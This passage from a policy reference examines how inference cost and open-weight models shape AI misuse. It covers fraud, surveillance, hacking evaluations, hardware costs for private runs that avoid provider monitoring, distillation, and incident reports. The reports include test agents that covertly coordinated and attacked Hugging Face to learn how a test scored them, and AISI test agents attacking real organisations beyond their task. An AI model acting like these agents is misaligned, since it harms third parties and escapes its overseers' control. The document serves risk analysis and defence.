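A successful fraud, unlike successful political persuasion, brings in money that can pay for more inference. Higher inference prices would therefore mostly discourage schemes that bring in little money or find very few victims. A physical shortage of chips would limit how many conversations a criminal could hold at once, but not the harm to each victim.

### State surveillance

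Mass surveillance needs little inference per person but has to cover millions of people every day. Suppose a government has a model read 2,000 tokens of messages a day from each of 10 million people. At the same assumed price, those 20 billion tokens would cost $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year. A rich state could afford this, but a poor one might not be able to. These figures only illustrate the scale and exclude the cost of collecting the messages.

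With fewer tokens, the government could watch fewer people, or it could search for keywords first and have the model read only the matching messages. A shortage of chips would then make surveillance cruder without ending it. Open weights would matter because a government could use them without a foreign company's permission and without any developer seeing what it was doing.

### Research that responds to large budgets

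Mathematics shows what very long runs can achieve when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had proposed or studied and that were unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose conjectures he considered important and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of inference and 72 hours.

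Epoch AI tested five models, and only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any of the conjectures. It solved two, for $218 and $247. In the accompanying paper, *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solution costs roughly $10,000 on average, since each attempt costs up to $300 and about 3% succeed.

A pricing error let attempts exceed the $300 limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated costs at an older model's rates and let attempts run until they had actually cost about $550. During that run, Astra disproved a third conjecture for $405, so the higher limit increased the number of solutions from two to three. Adamczewski and Bloom left this result out of the official score.

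Astra solved two conjectures in the official run, which cost roughly $20,000. Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets and different software. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000.

| Conjectures | Successful attempts | Cost of each successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10 of 10 | $47 to $271 |
| Three | 4 of 10 | $363 to $1,384 |
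| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none succeeded |

Epoch AI's attempts also left the remaining seven conjectures unsolved, but Astra completed fewer than two attempts at each. More attempts helped with the three conjectures in the middle group, but the first two did not need them and the 56 stayed unsolved at these budgets. Because the budgets and software varied, the figures do not form a curve like the one AISI measured for hacking, and Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic study.

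Success depended on the model as well as the money spent. Astra solved the two easiest conjectures every time, while the other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved neither under the same official limit. Those four models had only one attempt at each conjecture, so a few more attempts might have changed the result.

Progress since then has been fast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's results page, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Larger budgets, a better model or both could explain the increase. Epoch AI had complained in September that AI companies disclosed little about how they obtained such results, including how much computation they used.

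### What mathematical research can indicate about misuse

A proof or an exploit for widely used software may take a lot of inference to find but little or none to reuse. The same could be true of a dangerous discovery, such as a new method of attack. An individual might not be able to spend $220,000 on the search, but a state or a rich criminal group could. If the discovery became public, restricting weights or chips would not contain it.

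The comparison works best for research that a computer can check, such as Astra's proofs. But someone developing a weapon would eventually have to do experiments, and each round would take materials, skilled work and time. Extra inference might produce more candidate ideas than a laboratory could test.

Checking can also take a lot of compute in mathematics. An OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture with an 18-page argument, and a later translation into Lean took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI. A model may find a correct argument but run out of budget before translating it into Lean. The compute used per solution in this test may therefore overstate the compute needed to find the argument.

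*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* predicts that biological risks will become much higher once AI can significantly speed up weapons research. If that research needed runs like Astra's, computing power would matter more for inventing a new weapon than for explaining a known one. The mathematical results make this plausible, but they cannot show how useful inference would be in biology.

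### Harms by inference and number of successes

The table summarizes the evidence on both measures. Compute restrictions help least against advice to one would-be attacker and the persuasion of one important person, because both entries are small. They could matter more for other harms if chips are harder to get than the other things an attacker needs, such as an audience, a laboratory or access to private messages.

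| Harm | Inference for one success | Successes needed for serious harm | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to a novice on a known biological weapon | Probably small; at most 1.4 million tokens per person in the laboratory trial | One | Moderate on how much novices use; weak on whether more would help |
| Advice to a novice on a known chemical weapon | Probably small | One for a local attack | Weak; mostly by analogy with biology |
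| Development of a new weapon by a state or rich group | Possibly very large | One | Weak; by analogy with mathematics |
| Persuasion of one important person | About 10,000 tokens per conversation | One | Strong for opinions just after a text conversation; weak for important decisions |
| Mass political influence | About 10,000 tokens per conversation, possibly repeated | Thousands to millions | Strong for one conversation; weak for a whole campaign |
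| Fraud | Perhaps several million tokens per victim | One to harm a victim; thousands for a large scheme | Weak; one donation experiment and an invented example |
| State surveillance | Perhaps 2,000 tokens per person per day | Millions of people, every day | Very weak; calculation from assumed figures |
| Harmful research that a computer can check | Possibly thousands of dollars, including failures | One | Moderate for mathematics; weak for harmful uses |
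| Hacking | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt on a simulated company network | One for a chosen target; many for a criminal campaign | Strong in simulations; weak against active defenders |

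## Measurements of price, hardware and the lag of open models

Assessing the cost condition requires measurements of how often open-weight models succeed, what their tokens cost and what hardware they run on. AISI published many of these figures in July 2026, when it compared two open-weight models with the leading closed ones. The open models were GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

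### AISI's comparison

On 70 short hacking exercises, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. This held at all four levels of difficulty, from technically minded beginner to expert. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Open-weight models from January to September 2025 had been six to ten months behind in AISI's internal tests.

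AISI repeated the comparison with all 96 of its exercises and 50 million tokens per task, 20 times the earlier budget. Each open model still matched the same closed models, so the larger budget did not change how far the open models lagged.

Open models lagged further behind on long attacks. In "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated intrusion into a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking at the time, so DeepSeek's lag on this test must exceed AISI's headline figure of four to seven months. AISI treats the long tests as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them.

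AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warns that the result covers only hacking and does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

### A model that stopped with tokens to spare

In the long attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of 32 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11. It then stalled with some of its 100 million tokens unused, so money was not the obstacle at that point. In terms of the cost condition, the success rate s(b) stayed at zero while b kept growing.

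AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to plan and persist over a long job. The difference matters to an attacker because a human expert could get the model past one hard step, after which the remaining tokens would be useful again, while a model that cannot plan and persist needs help throughout.

A month later a larger open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got further on the same budget. AISI tested it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its American counterpart. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed models had finished it in six or seven of ten. K3's success rate is very uncertain, because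 one success in ten attempts gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 2% to 40%.

K3 was weaker at writing exploits. The institutes tested this with ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, with credit for partial progress. K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

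Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* partly answers the question AISI left open. K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. GLM-5.2 had often managed the early stages but never completed a scenario. K3 produced no verifiable results in open-ended research on real software. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with security knowledge than with reliability and efficiency over long runs, which favours the second explanation of GLM-5.2's stall. However, Irregular based this judgement on reading the runs, not on an experiment that isolates the cause.

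### GLM-5.3 and the gap in exploit writing

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be chance. Mythos Preview had appeared in April, and Anthropic had considered it too dangerous for general release.

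Independent results show a larger gap, and they deserve more weight here because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued publicly about the danger of such models. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate assessment with somewhat different tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten (The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*).

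Some of GLM-5.3's measured skill may also come from memory. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the clean version of a program can spot what someone has changed, but this would not help it find an undiscovered flaw that has always been in the program, because no clean version exists. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memory inflates the scores of both open and closed models, and its effect on the lag between them is unclear.

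### How many months behind

Other groups measure the lag with broader collections of tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) fits a statistical model in which the chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates both quantities from the results of many models on many tasks, then looks for the date at which the best American models had the same θ. Epoch AI similarly combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) applies the method to hacking alone.

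| Open-weight model | Evaluator | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of January to September 2025 | AISI | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | AISI | Short hacking exercises | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI | All subjects | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI | Short hacking exercises | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Long simulated attacks | just under 7 months |
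| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All subjects | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | CAISI, as The Straits Times reports | Hacking | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the lag in 2026 range from about four to eight months, but they differ on whether open models are further behind in hacking or in general. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 suggest that open models do comparatively well at hacking, and Epoch AI's suggest the opposite. The choice of tests probably explains much of this disagreement. Results vary even on the same benchmark. In the joint British and American test, the most capable models achieved code execution on about half of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, whereas Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 14% of attempts. The models, budgets and scoring must have differed.

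An average also hides large differences between subjects. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the three leading American models scored between 90.9% and 95.5%. When the task was to rewrite whole programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and the American models scored between 60.7% and 80.1%. These results suggest that closed models have a smaller lead in answering questions than in long practical work, although scores near the top of a test can conceal differences in ability. The best downloadable model may already be nearly as useful as a closed one for harms that depend on scientific advice.

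Months are also a poor measure of how far open models trail closed ones when progress is fast. AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, closed models can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as open models can if the lag is four months, and 2.8 times as long if it is seven months.

### What defenders do with the delay

The lag gives defenders time to repair software before everyone has a comparable model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software in the five months before the post. The post does not claim that all of them had been repaired.

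Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that an earlier release would have been a disaster. In early October he argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold as Mythos Preview, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that little seemed to have changed. By the end of the month, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by this view but admitted to being nervous about it. He points to a flaw that Epoch AI found in Firefox with GLM-5.3, which an attacker could exploit only by getting victims to visit a malicious website. But a month or two is a short time in which to judge, since break-ins are often discovered late.

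### The price of long runs

At the companies' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run of "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The table extends these averages to larger jobs.

| Model | One run of 100 million tokens | One billion tokens | 1,000 targets, one run each | 1,000 targets, ten runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
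| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | $850 | $85,000 | $850,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $460 | $46,000 | $460,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $12 | $1,190 | $11,900 |

An individual with a modest income could pay for a thousand runs with DeepSeek, or for a few with either of the others. A criminal group with some earlier profits could pay $46,000 or $85,000. Most individuals could afford the amount in the last column only with DeepSeek, but any of those amounts would be a small part of a state intelligence service's budget.

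These prices are far below the $5 per million tokens assumed in earlier examples. Opus works out at 85 cents per million and DeepSeek at just over one cent. The main reason is probably that an agent spends most of its tokens on rereading its own record, and providers charge much less for text that they have recently processed. CAISI allows for this when it sets budgets. It counts

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

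The agent described at the beginning of this reference works for 200 steps, adds 1,000 tokens at each step and processes 20 million tokens in all. If it writes half of the new text, its output is 100,000 tokens and its unique input is at most 200,000. The weighted total is 100,000 + 46,000 + 400,000 = 546,000 tokens, less than 3% of the raw count. At Anthropic's list price for these Opus models, $25 per million output tokens, the run would cost about $14. That is 68 cents per million tokens processed, close to AISI's average.

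So the $5 figure overstates the cost of long intrusions, by a factor of about six for Opus. It is still reasonable for short conversations, in which a model rereads little and most of the cost comes from new text.

### Price per run and price per success

GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through the simulated attack, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5. If every target resembled this network, spending $46,000 on a thousand runs would produce a thousand unfinished attacks. The cheapest model in the table is also the least capable at long attacks.

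K3 succeeded once in ten runs, which allows a rough estimate of cost per success. It used about a billion tokens per success, with a statistical uncertainty range from about 250 million to more than 5 billion. At GLM-5.2's average price, a billion tokens cost $460. K3 has four times as many weights as GLM-5.2. If it also costs four times as much per token, one success costs $1,840 and a thousand cost $1.84 million. A price of $1,840 would not stop a determined individual, but $1.84 million would stop most criminal groups unless earlier intrusions paid for later ones.

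For short tasks, AISI measured cost more directly, using only exercises that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per exercise, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These results apply only to work that is already easy for both models. AISI ran the open models through other providers but calculated their cost afterwards from the developers' advertised prices, so another user's actual bill might differ.

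Successful attacks by frontier models also had a moderate cost in late 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which used 73.1 million tokens. A thousand successes at the lower price would cost $168,000.

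That network had automated protection on its computers but no security staff watching it. A mistake in its router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so attacking a well-run company could cost much more. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, which a criminal paying for the public version would face.

### Evidence that price affects hackers' choices

Although these bills are small, some researchers believe that running costs influence attackers. In The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*, they said that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek's models, partly for their low cost and weak safeguards. They had not yet recorded an incident involving K3, which they think is too expensive for hackers to run.

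This is some of the only real-world evidence that cost steers attackers away from a capable open-weight model. It is indirect, because investigators often cannot identify the model behind an attack and K3 had been available for only a short time. The researchers inferred that cost was the reason, and nobody had asked the hackers. Even if the inference is right, the hackers used a cheaper model rather than giving up.

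A few hundred dollars for a network intrusion seems affordable, at least for state-backed hackers. The expense makes more sense if they want to run the model on their own machines, where no company records what they do.

### Running the largest models privately

The memory needed to hold a model's weights, in gigabytes, is roughly the number of weights in billions times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Storing the weights with fewer bits saves memory but makes the model somewhat less accurate. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in an 8-bit version, apparently the one Z.ai serves, and confirmed that it reproduced the developer's scores on two tests.

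The table shows the smallest number of H200s that could hold each model. The H200 is an Nvidia data-centre chip with 141 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Weights | H200s needed at 8 bits | H200s needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 3 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 700 billion | 5 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 20 | 10 |

The sizes come from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* for the Flash model, from eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* for the two larger GLM models, and from Irregular for K3. The chip counts leave little or no memory for the text the model is processing, so in practice an operator would use a standard eight-chip server for GLM-5.3 and two or three of them for K3.

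K3 needs so many chips to hold its weights in memory, not to do the arithmetic. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token. By the rule C ≈ 2NT, a run of 100 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^19 operations. If one H200 could hold the model, it could do that in roughly three hours at its theoretical peak, or perhaps a day at realistic speeds.

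An attacker can rent this hardware. Wei and colleagues paid less than $4.50 per hour for each of the older H100 chips in their hacking experiments. At an assumed $5 per hour for an H200, an eight-chip server costs $40 an hour, and two servers for a 4-bit version of K3 cost $80. If an agent works at the pace of GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median run took 15.4 hours, running it privately on one eight-chip server would cost $616 per run. This is 18 times the $34 cost of 73.1 million tokens at GLM-5.2's average advertised price.

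A commercial service is cheaper because many customers share each server, while a lone attacker pays for a whole one and leaves most of it idle. An attacker who ran 18 agents on the server at the same speed would pay about as much per run as a customer of the service. Running K3 one agent at a time on two rented servers would cost $1,232 per run. If one run in ten succeeded, each success would cost over $12,000 on average, unless several agents shared the hardware. Running costs are a greater obstacle than advertised prices suggest for someone who wants privacy and has only one target, and they matter less to a group with many targets.

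Buying makes sense only for long-term use. If a suitable machine costs $300,000, as assumed earlier, buying becomes cheaper than renting at $40 an hour after about 7,500 hours, or ten months of continuous use. The buyer's electricity bill would lengthen that period.

Many attackers need neither option. Because the weights are public, any cloud company can offer the model as a service, and an attacker can choose one that does little to screen its customers. Only attackers who trust no provider need private hardware.

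### Consumer machines

Home computers cannot hold the largest models, but smaller models have stayed close behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best open-weight models that can run on a single high-end gaming card matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. Such a card had 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 60 billion weights at 4 bits each. The estimate is based on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and developers may train small models with those tests in mind. Nobody has established a similar lag for long hacking tasks, on which even the largest open models did poorly until recently.

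GLM-5.3 Flash needs more hardware than a home computer but less than a data centre. At 4 bits it occupies about 160 gigabytes, which fits in some expensive desktop workstations, though it would run slowly there. Kumari describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave this model public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40. An attacker could reuse this kind of exploit against everyone who has not installed the latest update, and restrictions on renting chips would do little to prevent its development.

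### How fast the cost falls

Inference becomes cheaper when the price per token falls, or when newer models do the same job with fewer tokens or at a smaller size. In March 2025, Epoch AI measured the fall in price per token. It took an older model's score on a test and looked for the cheapest model that matched it at each later date. The price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the level, with a median of about 50.

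Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline, of roughly five to ten times a year. They measured the cost of running an entire benchmark, which rises when a model writes longer answers. A reasoning model may be cheap per token but expensive per question, so token prices alone exaggerate the saving. When they restricted the data to open-weight models and removed the effect of falling hardware prices, the decline was about three times a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

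For misuse, the cost of the whole job is the relevant quantity. If it falls by a factor of r each year, a job that costs C today comes within a budget B after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r) years

The thousand GLM-5.2 runs cost $46,000, so an attacker with $1,000 would have to wait for the price to fall 46-fold. That would take 3.5 years if prices fell threefold a year, 2.4 years at fivefold, 1.7 years at tenfold and about a year at Epoch AI's median rate. None of these rates comes from hacking tests, and they can't be applied to a job that no open model can complete, because such a job has no price.

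GLM-5.3 is an example of a capability becoming affordable without a fall in the price of tokens. According to eWeek, Z.ai built it on the same 700-billion-weight base as GLM-5.2 and credits its improvement entirely to further training. It therefore takes up the same amount of memory as GLM-5.2 and should need about as much arithmetic per token. GLM-5.2 completed none of Irregular's attack scenarios, but two months later GLM-5.3 completed three. On an internal Anthropic test of exploit writing, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 never did. GLM-5.3 may have used more tokens per task, so the cost of a run could still have risen. But an attacker who already had the hardware for GLM-5.2 could gain the new abilities by downloading GLM-5.3's weights.

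### Whether inference costs persist

Ord is less confident that the expense will go away. He has argued that much of the recent benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to reason for longer, which users have to pay for every time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly after a model first reaches it.

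The two positions are largely compatible because they concern different costs. Ord is mainly interested in the newest capabilities, whose price can stay high or even rise as developers use more inference to reach them. Epoch AI follows the price of one fixed capability over time. In the Zero Energy results, the same achievement cost $429 with one model and $168 with another that followed within three months, which illustrates Epoch AI's point. The results also fit Ord's, since $429 is well above the $85 that a full run of the easier range cost with Opus.

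Which cost matters for misuse depends on how the difficulty of the task changes over time. Explaining a known pathogen or writing a persuasive message stays about as difficult from year to year, so any cost barrier to these harms falls at the rate Epoch AI describes. Network defenders can use the same models to repair flaws and buy better protection. If they keep up, attackers will always need something close to the newest capability and will face the persistent costs that Ord describes. For attacks on organisations that rarely update their systems, the cost barrier falls as it does for the pathogen and persuasion tasks.

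If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model should match GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) between January and April 2027, though this is only an extrapolation. K3 and GLM-5.3 repeated parts of the April 2026 advance within a few months, but neither had shown performance comparable to Astra's on a hardened network.

### Distillation and the speed of catching up

Distillation is one possible reason for the short lag. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a US House committee. Both accusers compete with the companies they named, and outsiders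 cannot check the account records behind Anthropic's attribution.

How much the companies gained is less certain than whether they collected the data. The volume attributed to DeepSeek is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in a modern training run, although a small number of well-chosen examples can teach a model a style of working. Developers also routinely distil their own larger models into smaller ones, and the public web contains many answers written by AI models. Similarity between two models' answers is therefore weak evidence of deliberate copying.

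The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so much worse than the American models at writing exploits. If a closed model's safeguards block requests for exploits, the answers collected from it will contain few exploits, and a model trained on those answers may do well at general programming but lack this skill. The idea is plausible, but UK AISI and CAISI did not test it, and Moonshot may instead have given less attention to hacking. GLM-5.3's results on the same benchmark a few weeks later show that an open-weight developer can somehow overcome this weakness. Z.ai was not among the companies that Anthropic named in February.

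An AI company could also easily afford the long runs needed to distil hacking skill, since 1,000 successful intrusions of the Zero Energy kind would cost $168,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra. However, OpenAI's safeguards would hinder collecting them. A developer could avoid those safeguards by running its own open-weight model many times and training it on the successful runs, but only once the model succeeds often enough to learn from them.

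## Incident reports and the amount of inference they involved

Incident reports describe what people and AI agents have actually done, whereas tests and price lists show what an attacker could do with a given budget. Most reports give the number of agents, targets or messages, so readers have to estimate the number of tokens. Some incidents are deliberate misuse, in which a person chose the target. Others are tests in which agents did things nobody had asked for, often with fewer safeguards and more computation than a customer would get. These failed tests are evidence of what large-scale inference makes possible, but they are not evidence of what criminals choose to do with it.

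| Incident | Kind | Reported scale | Who supplied the computation | Did the harm need that scale? | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face, July 2026 | Unintended, in testing | About 1,200 agents, 700 of them in the attack | OpenAI | Unclear | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| AISI's hacking tests, July 2026 | Unintended, in testing | 10 of 122 runs | AISI, using Anthropic and OpenAI models | No known harm; single runs produced the attempts | AISI's security team |
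| Espionage campaign GTG-1002, September 2025 | Deliberate | About 30 targets | Anthropic's hosted service | Only to reach many targets | Anthropic |
| Hacktivist campaign, spring 2026 | Deliberate | One person, 42 targets, one month | Anthropic customers, through stolen keys | Only to reach many targets | Anthropic |
| Deceptive dating apps, April 2026 | Deliberate | 2.36 million messages in two weeks | Anthropic's service, through resellers | Yes, to reach many victims | Anthropic |
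| Surveillance platform in Mali, 2026 | Deliberate | About 25 million SIM cards | The operator's own machines | Probably not, for individual dossiers | Anthropic, during development |
| Biological research accounts, 2026 | Intent to harm not shown | From an hour's use to thousands of messages | Anthropic's service | No | Anthropic |

### The breach of Hugging Face

The breach began as a test of how well two OpenAI models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examine its records for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test scored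 their answers.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's production system and copied four private code repositories. They went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

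Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how many tokens the attack took, because the company withheld some figures on the length of the agents' records. If each of the 700 agents used 100 million tokens, AISI's limit for a simulated network attack, the total would be 70 billion. Long runs with Opus cost 85 cents per million tokens, and at that rate the attack would cost about $60,000, which a successful criminal group could afford. The true figure could be much higher, since OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can buy.

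It is unclear whether the attack needed 700 agents, and nobody has rerun it with ten to find out. Wijk and colleagues found that in earlier projects to trick the test's scoring software, the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. But OpenAI attributes the main chain of events in the breach itself to one instance of the internal model, although that instance could draw on what other agents had shared. After one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, hundreds used it within hours, so much of the activity may have been repetition.

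The large number of agents also made a rare discovery likely. Suppose one agent in 10,000 finds a useful weakness on its own. With 20,000 agents, there is an 86% chance that at least one finds it, and if they can communicate, the others can use it too. Scale also made it more likely that some agents would go beyond their instructions. A criminal wouldn't need that to happen by chance, because they would tell the agents what to attack. A deliberate copy of the breach might therefore need fewer agents than the accidental one did.

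OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board and the attack when their tasks were harder and they had used more reasoning tokens. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The findings are useful to developers assessing the danger of giving a persistent model a large budget and an impossible task, but they are little help in estimating how much inference a human attacker would need.

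Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI received an alert about activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it with the breach the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, and in late June staff traced another alert to the same hacking test but decided not to stop it.

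This delay is a problem for proposals to catch misuse by watching for heavy computation. OpenAI owned the models, had launched the agents and could read their records, yet took 11 days from the start of the July activity to notice that something was wrong. A cloud company that rents out chips would know much less about what its customers' agents were doing.

### Unsanctioned attacks in AISI's tests

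An AISI test later that month went wrong with far fewer agents. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI made 122 attempts at hacking challenges with several models. It found that agents had taken 19 actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of the attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block malicious hacking.

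AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. According to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes, the agents' attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, caused no harm.

Unsanctioned attacks occurred in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, with a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 5% to 14%. This rate combines different models, so it does not describe any one of them. At that rate, ten runs would have a 57% chance of producing at least one unsanctioned attack. A few runs can be enough for an attempt, but success may take more agents, more time or a better model. Comparing AISI's failures with the breach of Hugging Face does not show which of these matters most, because the two tests differed in all three.

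Other companies have had similar problems. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

### Espionage and crime on hosted models

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a group that used Claude to spy on companies and governments in September 2025. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them, according to The Hacker News (2025). MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes human operators directing several Claude agents. Underhill (2025) writes in *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* that the AI did up to 90% of the intrusion work.

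If the agents used 100 million tokens on each of the 30 target organisations, the campaign took 3 billion tokens, or about $2,550 at the price of long Opus runs. Ten such runs per target would have cost $25,500. A state-backed group could easily afford either sum. It needed scale only to attack all 30 at once, and could have spied on one for a thirtieth of the cost. The group could presumably have paid for chips and run an open-weight model, yet it chose a closed one whose developer could watch it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company detected the activity. At the time, open models were six to ten months behind in AISI's hacking tests, so the group may have cared more about the quality of the weights than about privacy.

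Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how AI-run attacks had spread to criminals and individuals, using cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one case, a single French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) attacked 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account at that customer's expense. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

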